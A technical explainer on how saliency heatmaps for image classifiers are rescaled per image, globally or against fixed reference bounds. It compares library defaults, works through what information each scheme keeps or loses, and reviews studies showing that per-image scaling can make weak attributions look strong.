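# Per-image and global normalisation of saliency heatmaps

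## What is a saliency heatmap, and where does its colour scale come from?

A saliency heatmap is a coloured picture that marks which parts of an image contributed most to a neural network's output. People use such pictures mainly to check image classifiers. A network labels a photograph "greyhound", say, and the heatmap indicates whether the label came from the dog or from something lying beside it. (The second does happen: in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, one method highlighted only the book next to the dog.)

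A saliency heatmap displays an array of numbers as colours. An explanation method gives each pixel or region a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to the output, and the attributions for one image make up its attribution map. The output is usually a logit, the classifier's raw score for one class before conversion to a probability. The colour of an attribution depends on which value the software puts at the top of the colour scale, so an attribution of 0.02 can come out dark blue or bright red. The software can take that value from the image's own map, in which case red means "strong for this image", or from a whole set of maps, in which case red means "strong for this set".

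The common methods arrive at their numbers in different ways:

- Gradient methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so the attribution is the rate at which the score would change under a tiny change in that pixel.
- Integrated Gradients averages such derivatives along a straight path from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
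- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed into it.
- Class activation mapping (CAM) combines a network's late feature maps into a coarse map of where they support a class, and Grad-CAM generalises it by taking the weights from gradients.
- Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how far the output moves.

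*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) gives the formula below for Integrated Gradients, where $f$ is the chosen output, $x$ is the image, $\bar{x}$ is the baseline and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In practice, the paper replaces the integral with a sum of 50 steps.

$$\text{IG}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

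The attributions in an Integrated Gradients map also add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness that plain gradients lack. The raw values from different methods therefore have different units, which matters when several maps share a scale.

### From raw numbers to picture

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a gradient method returns 150,528 attributions, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. A heatmap shows one number per pixel, so the software first combines the three channels, and libraries do this differently. If a pixel has attributions of +3, −2 and −1, Captum, Meta's attribution library for the PyTorch framework, adds them and gets 0, so the pixel doesn't show up in the heatmap. The greyscale function in the *Saliency Library* from PAIR, a research group at Google, adds their absolute values and gets 6.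 CAM and Grad-CAM don't need this step because their maps already have one value per position.

The software then handles the sign of each attribution. It can keep positive and negative values apart, drop one kind, or take absolute values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the right choice depends on the images. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest that this is because the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones. The choice does not arise for Grad-CAM, because its last operation sets all negative values to zero.

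Clipping and rescaling then set the colour scale. Clipping cuts off extreme values, and rescaling converts the result to a standard range, usually 0 to 1.

A colour map then assigns a colour to each rescaled number. This doesn't change which attribution is at the top of the scale, but a colour map that doesn't suit the rescaling can still distort the picture. *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for Zennit, another attribution library, gives the example of a heatmap with values from −0.5 to 1.0, drawn in a blue-white-red colour map with white in the middle. If the software stretches this range over 0 to 1, a raw value of zero lands at one third, inside the blue part, and the heatmap looks mostly negative. Zennit's alternative setting finds the largest absolute value, here 1.0, and stretches −1.0 to 1.0 over the colours, so that zero is white.

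Finally, the software usually lays the colours over the photograph. In the explanation toolkit of MindSpore (2021), Huawei's machine-learning framework, the rescaled value determines the opacity as well as the colour. The code multiplies the value by 1.2 to set the opacity, so the overlay is invisible where the value is 0 and covers the photograph completely where it is above about 0.83. In this toolkit, the choice of scale therefore affects both a region's colour and whether a viewer can see that colour.

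### The scaling schemes

Write $A_i(p)$ for the attribution at position $p$ of image $i$, after pooling and the choice of sign, and $S_i(p)$ for the number that goes to the colour map. Min-max rescaling subtracts a minimum $m$ and divides by the range:

$$S_i(p) = \frac{A_i(p) - m}{M - m}$$

Max scaling only divides, so zero stays zero:

$$S_i(p) = \frac{A_i(p)}{M}$$

For signed maps $M$ is the largest absolute value, and the results run from −1 to 1.

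Percentile clipping comes before either of these. It picks a percentile $q$, finds the value $P_q$ below which $q$ per cent of the attributions lie, and lowers everything above it to that value:

$$A'_i(p) = \min\big(A_i(p),\, P_q\big)$$

For signed maps, the usual form of clipping takes a percentile of the absolute values and limits the map to plus or minus that value. SignXAI's code, for example, uses the 99th percentile and then divides the clipped map by it.

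None of these formulas determines where $m$, $M$ and $P_q$ come from, and there are three answers in use. Per-image normalisation computes them from one map alone:

$$m_i = \min_p A_i(p), \qquad M_i = \max_p A_i(p)$$

Global normalisation computes them once from all the maps in a set and applies them to every map in it:

$$m = \min_{i,\,p} A_i(p), \qquad M = \max_{i,\,p} A_i(p)$$

Fixed reference bounds come from a separate set of images $R$, and the software applies them to every new map that arrives:

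$$m_R = \min_{j \in R,\; p} A_j(p), \qquad M_R = \max_{j \in R,\; p} A_j(p)$$

If a new map contains values outside these bounds, the software has to clip them to 0 or 1. The advantage of fixed bounds is that they don't change when images are added. Under global normalisation, one additional image with a very strong attribution changes $M$ and therefore the colours of every heatmap in the set.

Any of the formulas, including those that clip, can take its constants from any source; a percentile, for example, can be computed over one map or a thousand. MindSpore's documentation has a toy map with the six values 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the set contains one other map, with values from 0 to 3.6. Normalising the toy map then gives the following values.

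| Raw attribution | Per-image min-max | Per-image max scaling | Global min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

### Where the per-image habit comes from

The *SmoothGrad* paper gives an early and explicit reason for clipping and rescaling maps. SmoothGrad reduces noise by making many copies of an image, adding random noise to each, and averaging their gradient maps. When drawing such maps, Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest. They report that, without a correction, maps may end up "almost entirely black". They therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, a step they also credit to the Integrated Gradients paper of the same year.

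Capping attributions at the 99th percentile before scaling stops a few extreme values from making the rest of the map too dark to read. If one pixel has an attribution of 100 and a typical pixel has 1, dividing by the maximum puts the typical pixel at 0.01. On a grey scale with 256 levels that is level 2 or 3, which the eye can't distinguish from black. If the 99th percentile is 5, capping there puts the same pixel at 0.2, or level 51. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the cap gives about 500 pixels the same maximum value and makes the other 49,700 or so legible.

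The problem Smilkov and colleagues wanted to fix occurs within a single map, so a cap computed from that map is enough to fix it. Their advice on visualisation doesn't cover whether images shown side by side should share a cap. For photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they computed one map per class, rescaled each separately to the range 0 to 1, and subtracted the second from the first. This rescaling gives a class with weak gradients the same range as a class with strong ones before the subtraction.

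Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) adopted this recipe in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* to compare methods fairly. They take the absolute value, sum over the three colour channels, cap at the 99th percentile, then divide and clip to the range 0 to 1.

The conclusion about pictures in one of their theoretical arguments also depends on it. They compare a map computed from the gradient of the loss (a measure of the network's error) with one that also takes the curvature of the loss into account. They prove that when the network is confident and there are many classes, the second map is almost a constant multiple of the first. They treat the two maps as equivalent because multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change the visualisation. That is right if each map gets its own normalisation constants. But the multiple in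 their proof depends on the size of the gradient for each image, so the two maps could look different if the constants are shared across images.

### What the software does by default

Most of the common packages scale each map separately. Besides the packages above, the table below includes pytorch-grad-cam, a Grad-CAM library with copies of its image code on Hugging Face; MONAI, a medical imaging framework; and HistoX, whose gradient module uses PAIR's saliency classes.

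| Software | Default rule | Source of the constants |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, greyscale function | Absolute values, percentile clipping, rescaling to 0–1 | One map |
| pytorch-grad-cam | Min-max rescaling | One map, even within a batch |
| Captum | Clipping by share of total attribution, then max scaling | One map |
| MindSpore | Min-max rescaling | One map |
| Zennit | Min-max rescaling | The input's own minimum and maximum |
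| MONAI | Min-max rescaling in reverse, with the minimum at 1 and the maximum at 0 | The input's own minimum and maximum |
| HistoX, given a list of images | Common lower and upper bound | All maps in the list |

In pytorch-grad-cam, the scaling function processes a batch of maps one at a time. It subtracts each map's minimum and divides by the largest remaining value plus 0.0000001, which prevents division by zero. An older copy of the file on Hugging Face also contains the overlay function, which adds the coloured map to the photograph and divides the sum by its own largest value. A user who skips the scaling function and supplies globally scaled maps therefore still gets one division per image, although this one acts on the brightness of the blend.

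Captum's clipping rule resembles the 99th-percentile rule, but its cutoff depends on a share of the total attribution rather than a share of the pixels. The code sorts the absolute attributions, adds them up from the smallest, and stops when the running total reaches 98 per cent of the whole. The value at that point becomes the divisor, and everything above it gets the top colour. In a map of 1,000 pixels, suppose 999 have the value 1 and one has the value 999. The 99th percentile is 1, so a cap there reduces the outlier to 1. Captum's divisor is 999, which leaves all the other pixels at about a thousandth of the scale. Smilkov and colleagues used their cap to prevent this problem. The example is extreme, but Captum's rule never clips a pixel that has more than 2 per cent of the total attribution.

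Captum also selects the sign before it computes the divisor, so a picture of the positive attributions and a picture of the negative ones have different scales, even when both come from the same map. When the divisor falls below 0.00001, the code issues a warning that the result "may be misleading" but still draws the stretched map. The function has arguments for the outlier percentage and the colour map but none for external bounds, so anyone who wants shared constants has to do the scaling and drawing elsewhere.

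Other packages give users more control over the scaling. MindSpore's function accepts only one two-dimensional map, so it can't pool several, but users can turn off the rescaling and supply values they have scaled themselves. Zennit's *vmin* and *vmax* arguments override the automatic bounds, and passing the same pair for every image gives global normalisation or fixed reference bounds. PAIR's functions take the percentile as an argument, and a second version for signed maps rescales to the range −1 to 1 and leaves zero unchanged. Google Cloud's explanation service also lets users set the clipping percentiles and colour map.

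Only HistoX automatically applies the same normalisation constants to several images, and only when the user submits them as a list. Its code, under the comment "Normalize together", takes the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound in the list and applies them to every map. A single image gets its own scale, so the same photograph can look different depending on whether the user submits it alone or with others. MONAI's default normaliser reverses the scale by turning the smallest attributions into the largest numbers, so a colour map with red at the top would show the least important regions in red.

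The per-image formula is still current in published work. Fatima, Zia and colleagues (2026), in *HMC-net*, describe a classifier that sorts mammograms into normal, benign and malignant, and they print the scaling step of their heatmaps as an equation:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L_{\text{final}} - \min(L_{\text{final}})}{\max(L_{\text{final}}) - \min(L_{\text{final}})}$$

Here $L_{\text{final}}$ is one Grad-CAM++ map after its negative values have been removed and it has been enlarged to the size of the image. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights individual positions. The map has to be enlarged because the network's last convolutional layer typically has only 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. For ordinary Grad-CAM, the paper gives the same formula with an extra dimension for a batch of images. Read literally, that version would take one minimum and one maximum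 over the whole batch, but the Grad-CAM++ equation suggests that they are meant to be taken over each map separately.

Fatima and colleagues also use Score-CAM, which uses min-max rescaling to compute the raw attributions, before anyone chooses a colour scale for them. Score-CAM rescales each of the network's feature maps to the range 0 to 1, multiplies the mammogram by the result, and uses the class score for this masked image as the feature map's weight.

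## What information does each kind of rescaling keep, and what does it remove?

Three small attribution maps of four pixels each are enough to work this out:

$$A = (0, 2, 4, 8), \qquad B = (0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08), \qquad C = (-4, 0, 0, 1)$$

B is A divided by 100. In C, one pixel counts strongly against the class, two contribute nothing and one counts weakly in its favour. The table shows the values passed to the colour map under four rules. The constants in the global rules come from all twelve attributions, so the minimum is −4 and the maximum is 8, which is also the largest absolute value.

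| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image min-max | (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0.8, 0.8, 1) |
| Per-image max scaling | (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) | (−1, 0, 0, 0.25) |
| Global min-max | (0.333, 0.5, 0.667, 1) | (0.333, 0.335, 0.337, 0.34) | (0, 0.333, 0.333, 0.417) |
| Global max scaling | (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01) | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.125) |

Both per-image rules make A and B identical. Per-image min-max also puts C's two zero pixels at 0.8, close to the top of the scale. The global rules keep A and B distinct but make B almost flat.

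### What per-image min-max rescaling keeps

For any single map, min-max rescaling is a straight line:

$$S_i(p) = a_i A_i(p) + b_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{M_i - m_i}, \qquad b_i = \frac{-m_i}{M_i - m_i}$$

Per-image rescaling applies a separate linear function to each image's map. The slope $a_i$ is 0.125 for A, 12.5 for B and 0.2 for C, and the intercept $b_i$ is 0 for A and B and 0.8 for C. The slope is positive for every map that isn't constant, so rescaling preserves the order of pixel attributions within each map.

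It preserves ratios of differences too. The intercept cancels in each subtraction, and the slope cancels in the division:

$$\frac{S_i(p) - S_i(q)}{S_i(r) - S_i(s)} = \frac{a_i\,[A_i(p) - A_i(q)]}{a_i\,[A_i(r) - A_i(s)]} = \frac{A_i(p) - A_i(q)}{A_i(r) - A_i(s)}$$

In A, the gap between 4 and 8 is twice the gap between 2 and 4. After rescaling, the gap between 0.5 and 1 is still twice the gap between 0.25 and 0.5. MONAI's reversed default is also a straight line, but with a negative slope, so it turns A into (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0). This keeps the ratios of differences but reverses the order.

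Some measures depend only on these surviving properties, so they give the same score before and after per-image rescaling. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) worked this out in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* for models that predict where people look in a picture. One common score, the area under the ROC curve, moves a threshold through the map and counts how many of the viewers' gaze points lie above it. It uses only the order of the values, so it stays the same under any change that keeps that order. Pearson's correlation also uses the sizes of the gaps between values, but it stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount, so A and B get the same result on both scores.

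Removing differences in scale can be the aim of rescaling. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two families of image networks, takes the absolute values of each map and then applies min-max rescaling. The stated purpose is to make the metrics depend on where the attributions lie, not on arbitrary differences in scale between methods.

### What it removes

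Per-image min-max rescaling does not generally preserve the ratios between pixel values. Adding 10 to every pixel of A gives (10, 12, 14, 18), which rescales to the same map as A, (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1). The last pixel of the shifted map is 1.5 times the second before rescaling and four times the second after. Rescaling preserves A's ratios only because A's minimum is 0.

Signs disappear in the same way. Subtracting 8 from every pixel of A gives (−8, −6, −4, 0), a map in which three pixels count against the class and the fourth contributes nothing. Rescaling turns this map into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1) too. If red marks the highest values, the pixel that contributes nothing is the reddest, and a viewer would take it for the main evidence for the class.

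An attribution of zero is rescaled to the intercept $b_i$, which varies from image to image. A rescaled value of 0.8 means "no contribution" in C, but in A it would stand for an attribution of 6.4. The lower a map's minimum, the higher its zero, and *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) argues that this shift causes failures to locate objects. When all attributions are positive, zero falls below the rescaled range, and the weakest pixel gets the colour for zero even though it contributes something. For maps that can't be negative, Zennit's documentation therefore suggests fixing the lower bound at 0 instead of using the map's minimum.

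Per-image min-max rescaling also removes the heatmap's original sum, which matters for methods with completeness. Suppose A, B and C come from such a method. Their sums are 14, 0.14 and −3, so the first image raised the logit by 14 over the baseline, the second barely changed it, and the third lowered it by 3. After rescaling, the sums are 1.75, 1.75 and 2.6. C has the largest sum, although its image is the only one that lowered the logit.

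Per-image normalisation also makes values incomparable between maps, because a rescaled value of 1 stands for 8 in A, 0.08 in B and 1 in C. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) similarly criticise CAM because its max-scaled values can only be read relative to the largest value in the same image. They doubt that anyone could explain this to an end user who doesn't know machine learning. They also write that CAM maps need a fixed range to be compared consistently across many images. A fixed range isn't sufficient, though, because per-image normalisation gives A and B the same range, 0 to 1, but units that differ by a factor of 100.

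The textbook describes the CAM formulas as non-linear. Min-max rescaling applies a straight line to the values in any one map, but the line depends on the map, so averaging maps before rescaling gives a different result from averaging them afterwards. The average of A and C is (−2, 1, 2, 4.5), which min-max rescaling turns into (0, 0.46, 0.62, 1). Rescaling A and C first and then averaging gives (0, 0.525, 0.65, 1).

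### Two numbers restore the map

All of these losses come from dropping two numbers, the map's minimum and its maximum. Anyone who has them can reverse the formula:

$$A_i(p) = m_i + (M_i - m_i)\, S_i(p)$$

With a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8, the rescaled value 0.25 becomes 2 again. With 0 and 0.08 it becomes 0.02, and with −4 and 1, C's 0.8 becomes 0. The minimum and maximum can't be recovered from the rescaled heatmap alone, because for any $m$ and any larger $M$, the formula produces a map that rescales to the same picture. Rescaling therefore always removes two numbers per map, whether the map has four pixels or the 50,176 of a 224 by 224 image.

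Completeness can supply one of the two. If the attributions of a map with $n$ pixels sum to a known change in the logit, then

$$\sum_p A_i(p) = n\, m_i + (M_i - m_i) \sum_p S_i(p)$$

For A, the left side is 14, $n$ is 4 and the rescaled values sum to 1.75. With a minimum of 0, the equation gives a maximum of 8. This works only if the software combined the colour channels by adding them, because taking absolute values changes the sum.

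The simplest remedy is to print the minimum and maximum beside the heatmap, or to draw a colour bar labelled in raw units. Matplotlib, the plotting library that many Python tools use, has an inverse function that converts a position on the colour scale back to a data value, but it can only recover the values that Matplotlib was given. Captum normalises the attributions before passing them to Matplotlib with fixed limits, 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. Its optional colour bar is therefore labelled in normalised units, and A and B get identical colour bars as well as identical heatmaps.

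Per-image max scaling removes only one number per map, the divisor. For C the divisor is 4, and the result, (−1, 0, 0, 0.25), keeps the signs, the zeros and the 4:1 ratio in strength between the negative and positive pixels. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attribution methods on synthetic tasks with known answers, uses a variant with separate divisors for positive and negative values. This turns C into (−1, 0, 0, 1), which keeps the signs and zeros but makes the two nonzero pixels look equally strong.

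The largest value is also an unreliable divisor, because a single pixel determines it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the maximum of a sample from a normal distribution keeps growing with sample size, whereas other quantiles converge. The paper accepts dividing by the maximum for displaying maps to people, but rejects it for tests that measure how much randomising the network's parameters changes a map.

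### Shared constants: interval and ratio scales

Global normalisation applies the same linear function to every map in the set. The information it keeps depends on whether that function maps zero to zero. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguishes these two cases by classifying scales according to the changes one can make to their numbers without spoiling their use. An interval scale allows replacing $x$ with $ax + b$. His example is temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where zero is arbitrary, so differences are meaningful but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has an absolute zero and allows only multiplication, as in converting inches to feet. Narens (1981) gives the same definitions and requires the multiplier to be positive, which rules out reversals like MONAI's.

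Global min-max rescaling preserves order and ratios of differences across the whole set as well as within each map, but it changes the ratios between values when it moves zero. A's values still span 100 times the range of B's (0.667 against 0.00667), but A's peak is only about three times B's (1 against 0.34), although the raw ratio is 100. Pixels that contribute nothing sit at 0.333 in all three maps. One mark on a shared legend can show this zero point, which is better than a zero that moves from image to image, but those pixels still get a third of full colour. Without C, the minimum of the set would be 0, so zero would be at the bottom of the scale.

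Global max scaling divides every attribution by the same number, here 8, so it only changes the units. Zero stays at zero, signs don't change, and A's peak is still 100 times B's. The sums become 1.75, 0.0175 and −0.375, each an eighth of the original, so if the method satisfies completeness, they stay proportional to the change in the logit. Centring zero in a signed colour map also loses no information, because it shifts every map by the same known constant.

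| Rule | Ratios of values within a map | Comparisons between maps | Numbers needed to restore 1,000 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image min-max | Only if the minimum is 0 | None | 2,000 |
| Per-image max scaling | Yes | None | 1,000 |
| Global min-max | Only if the set's minimum is 0 | Order and differences | 2 |
| Global max scaling | Yes | Order, differences and ratios | 1 |

When the smallest value in the set is 0, as is common with absolute values, the two global rules coincide.

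Treating attributions as ratio-scale data makes sense if zero means "no contribution" and the unit is the same in every image. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, assume that the unit is the same, at least within one method. They trained networks to detect damage in barley grains. To make their heatmaps comparable, they divide all maps by one shared value, the 99th percentile of the set, and use a colour map with white at zero. Dividing by a shared value preserves the ratios in the raw numbers, but whether those ratios mean anything depends on the method and the model.

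Fixed reference bounds keep the same information as global normalisation for values within the bounds. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that maps where a concept appears in an image, fixes its bounds separately for each concept. In an ablation study that used each image's own minimum and maximum instead, activation rose substantially on images that lacked the concept.

### Clipping, absolute values and ranks

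Some common steps remove more than the scaling constants, and no printed minimum or maximum can undo them.

Clipping gives all values beyond a bound the same value as the bound. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) pools all attributions from a set of images, takes a lower and an upper percentile of the pool, and sets everything below the lower one to 0 and everything above the upper one to 1. If the two percentiles are 0 and 4 for the example set, A becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 1) and C becomes (0, 0, 0, 0.25). A's two strongest pixels are now equal, as are C's negative pixel and its two zeros. If the legend gives the bounds, a reader can learn only that the top colour means "4 or more". Matplotlib's documentation warns that clipped values become indistinguishable from the boundary and may mislead. Its normaliser does not clip by default, so a colour map can show out-of-range values in separate colours.

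Taking absolute values removes the sign of each pixel's value. C becomes (4, 0, 0, 1), and per-image rescaling then gives the top colour to the pixel that counts against the class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps both ways, with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative importance.

Rank-based methods keep only the order of the pixel values, so their output is ordinal in Stevens's classification. Tětková and colleagues use one to average maps from different explanation methods, whose raw values have very different ranges. They convert each map to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without changing the order of its pixels. This conversion makes (0, 2, 4, 8) and (0, 1, 2, 100) identical, so it removes the information that one pixel dominates the second map. Bylinskii and colleagues report that the MIT Saliency Benchmark,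 a public ranking of gaze-prediction models, matched all submitted maps to a common distribution until September 2014, when it stopped because the matching inflated some models' scores and deflated others'.

Dividing by the sum turns a map of non-negative values into something like a probability distribution. The sum of a signed map can be negative, however, and dividing by it then reverses every sign. C sums to −3, so the division gives (1.33, 0, 0, −0.33), and the pixel that counted most strongly against the class now appears to support it.

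### Constant and nearly constant maps

If all pixels of a map have the same attribution, its range is zero and min-max rescaling gives 0/0. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025), which scores the nodes of a graph instead of pixels, gives the formula on the condition that the maximum and minimum differ. For the map (5, 5, 5, 5), Matplotlib returns 0 everywhere, so the map is blank. Captum divides by 5 and returns 1 everywhere, so the same map is fully saturated. For an all-zero map, Captum returns zeros and issues a warning.

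Nearly constant maps are more misleading, because the formula works and the picture looks normal. Per-image min-max turns (5, 5.001, 5.002, 5.004) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1), the same picture as A. If the differences are only numerical noise, the heatmap shows that noise as a clear pattern. Max scaling avoids the problem here, since all four values land between 0.999 and 1. It doesn't help when the noise is near zero, because both per-image rules turn (0, 0.000002, 0.000004, 0.000008) into A's picture.

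The small constant that pytorch-grad-cam adds to its divisor does little to stop a nearly flat map from being stretched across the colour scale. The constant is 0.0000001, so a map whose values span only 0.000001 still reaches 0.91 on that scale. Printing the map's minimum and maximum would reveal the problem, as would using a shared scale if at least one other map in the set had a much wider range.

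### Display precision

Most image files and screens use 8 bits per colour channel, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. Under global max scaling, B's values correspond to levels 0, 0.64, 1.28 and 2.55. Rounding gives 0, 1, 1 and 3, and dropping the decimals gives 0, 0, 1 and 2. Either way, two of B's four values merge, and B looks practically black on a grey scale. Global min-max is no better, because B's whole range covers less than two levels, from 85 to about 86.7.

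If the software rounds down to whole levels, a non-negative map whose peak is below 1/255 of the shared maximum looks the same as a map of zeros. In the example, this limit is 8/255, or about 0.031. Rounding to the nearest level halves the limit. A signed scale with zero in the middle doubles it, because only about 127 levels remain on each side.

Detail is lost only when the software turns numbers into colours, so the raw array still contains the weak map. But if someone saves only the picture, the lost values can't be recovered, even with the shared maximum. Under global scaling, one colour level covers 0.031 in raw units, more than a third of B's entire range. Under per-image min-max scaling, one level of B's heatmap covers 0.0003. A separately scaled heatmap with its minimum and maximum printed beside it therefore preserves B about 100 times more finely than a globally scaled one, although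 only the global version shows at a glance how weak B is.

File formats can also remove information. Bylinskii and colleagues note that JPEG files keep only 8 bits per pixel and that compression artefacts can have a large effect where saliency is low. They recommend uncompressed formats and suggest storing probability maps as logarithms, which cover a wider range and preserve small values. Stevens allows logarithms only on ratio scales, so they suit only attribution maps whose zero hasn't moved. They also need a separate rule for the zeros and negative values in C.

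## How can a separate scale for each image mislead?

Per-image min-max rescaling gives the top colour to the strongest pixel of every map that has any variation, however small that pixel's attribution is. Suppose a network scores two photographs for the class "dog", and the strongest attribution is 8 in a photograph of a dog and 0.08 in one of an empty lawn. If the top colour is red, both heatmaps will have a bright red patch. Someone who reads red as "strong evidence for a dog" will mistake the lawn's weak attributions for strong evidence.

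Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) show the effect in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, using a classifier that tells cats from dogs with 99 per cent accuracy. They drew class activation maps for "dog", each on its own scale. A photograph of a cat showed higher activation than a correctly classified photograph of a dog, and unknown inputs also showed considerable activation. A classifier this accurate rarely confuses the two animals, so the strong colours on the cat probably come from the rescaling rather than the network.

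Most CAM software makes the problem worse by setting negative values to zero before it rescales. For example, a cat photograph might have the raw map (−6, −3, 0.1, 0.2) for "dog". The negative values, which count against "dog", are much larger in size than the positive ones. Setting them to zero gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2), and min-max rescaling turns that into (0, 0, 0.5, 1). The heatmap then shows a red region and an intermediate one, but none of the evidence against "dog".

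Li and colleagues replace the separate scales with one curve for the whole dataset, with constants computed from the dataset's 10th and 90th percentiles, and they keep the negative values. They test the result by measuring how well a map's average activation agrees with the logit. Agreement rose on all eight of their datasets, five of them medical, by between about 11 and 64 per cent. This support is weaker than it looks because in plain CAM, as Mucsányi and colleagues write the model, the logit is the average of the raw map, so a scale that preserves strength is almost certain to agree with it. The experiment also changes the scale and the treatment of negative values at the same time. It does confirm that scaling each map separately discards information about the logit that the raw maps contained.

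A few very weak maps do not reach full colour because many programs add a small constant to the divisor. If a map runs from 0 to $M$ and the constant is $\varepsilon$, its brightest pixel gets the value $M/(M+\varepsilon)$, which is below one half whenever $M$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM still produces some nearly blank heatmaps after normalisation for this reason. A smaller constant would brighten them, but the paper notes that finding the right size takes trial and error. The constant therefore acts as a threshold that viewers cannot identify from the picture. Maps far above it reach full colour, and maps below it stay dark.

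### Images with and without the target

The ablation study in *Visual-TCAV* measures how much false colour per-image rescaling adds. Its maps show where a network recognises a concept such as "striped", whatever class it predicts, so they aren't strictly attribution maps. The rescaling problem is the same, though, and the experiment has a known right answer for every pixel, which most heatmap studies lack.

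The researchers used photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They stamped a letter in a coloured square onto every training image at a random position and size, with C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras. They then trained a network with six convolutional layers on these images. For each letter, they took 200 test images stamped with it and 200 images of the same class without it. They computed concept maps at the last three convolutional layers, which have 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions, and averaged the results over the three layers.

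*Visual-TCAV* normally scales its maps with fixed reference bounds. The user supplies example images that show the concept, $R^+$, and negative examples that don't, $R^-$. Each example map yields one number, its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. The upper bound $u$ is the median of these numbers over the positive examples, and the lower bound $\ell$ is the median over the negative ones:

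$$u = \operatorname*{median}_{j \in R^+} \frac{\sum_p A_j(p)^2}{\sum_p A_j(p)}, \qquad \ell = \operatorname*{median}_{j \in R^-} \frac{\sum_p A_j(p)^2}{\sum_p A_j(p)}$$

The software then clips every new map to these bounds and stretches the result over the range 0 to 1:

$$S_i(p) = \frac{\min\big(\max(A_i(p),\, \ell),\, u\big) - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

The contraharmonic mean gives strong pixels more weight than an ordinary mean but, unlike the maximum, doesn't depend on a single pixel. For the map (0, 2, 4, 8) it is 84/14, or 6, while the ordinary mean is 3.5 and the maximum is 8. With an upper bound of 6 and a lower bound of 1, that map becomes (0, 0.2, 0.6, 1). The map (0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08) becomes four zeros, because all its values are below what the negative examples typically produce.

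The ablation compares these bounds with per-image min-max rescaling and with two variants, one that uses each example map's maximum instead and one that uses its ordinary mean. For tagged images, it reports a mean squared error that balances mistakes inside the tag against mistakes outside it, and the overlap between the map and the tag's true position. For untagged images, where an ideal map would be blank, it reports the average value of the rescaled map.

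| Tag | Source of the bounds | Error, tagged images (lower is better) | Overlap, tagged images (higher is better) | Mean activation, untagged images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Examples, contraharmonic mean | 0.0449 | 0.4252 | 0.0028 |
| C | Examples, maximum | 0.0496 | 0.4601 | 0.0001 |
| C | Examples, ordinary mean | 0.1055 | 0.2459 | 0.0337 |
| C | Each image's own minimum and maximum | 0.0419 | 0.3995 | 0.4406 |
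| T | Examples, contraharmonic mean | 0.0430 | 0.4460 | 0.0012 |
| T | Examples, maximum | 0.0584 | 0.4449 | 0.0003 |
| T | Examples, ordinary mean | 0.0982 | 0.2743 | 0.0169 |
| T | Each image's own minimum and maximum | 0.0447 | 0.4139 | 0.2668 |

With per-image rescaling, the average position in an image without a C sits at 44 per cent of the colour scale, compared with 0.3 per cent under the standard fixed bounds, which is about 157 times lower. For T, the ratio is about 222. The rescaled averages are probably so high because the strongest response in an untagged image is only slightly stronger than the rest, so stretching it to the top of the scale also raises large areas of the image.

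Per-image rescaling performs well on the tagged images. It has the lowest error of the four schemes for C, and its overlap for both tags is only slightly below that of the standard bounds. A researcher who tested only on images that contain the target, as localisation benchmarks often do, would find no reason to avoid it.

The choice of fixed bounds also matters. Bounds from ordinary means gave more than twice the error of per-image rescaling on tagged images, but 13 to 16 times lower activation on untagged images.

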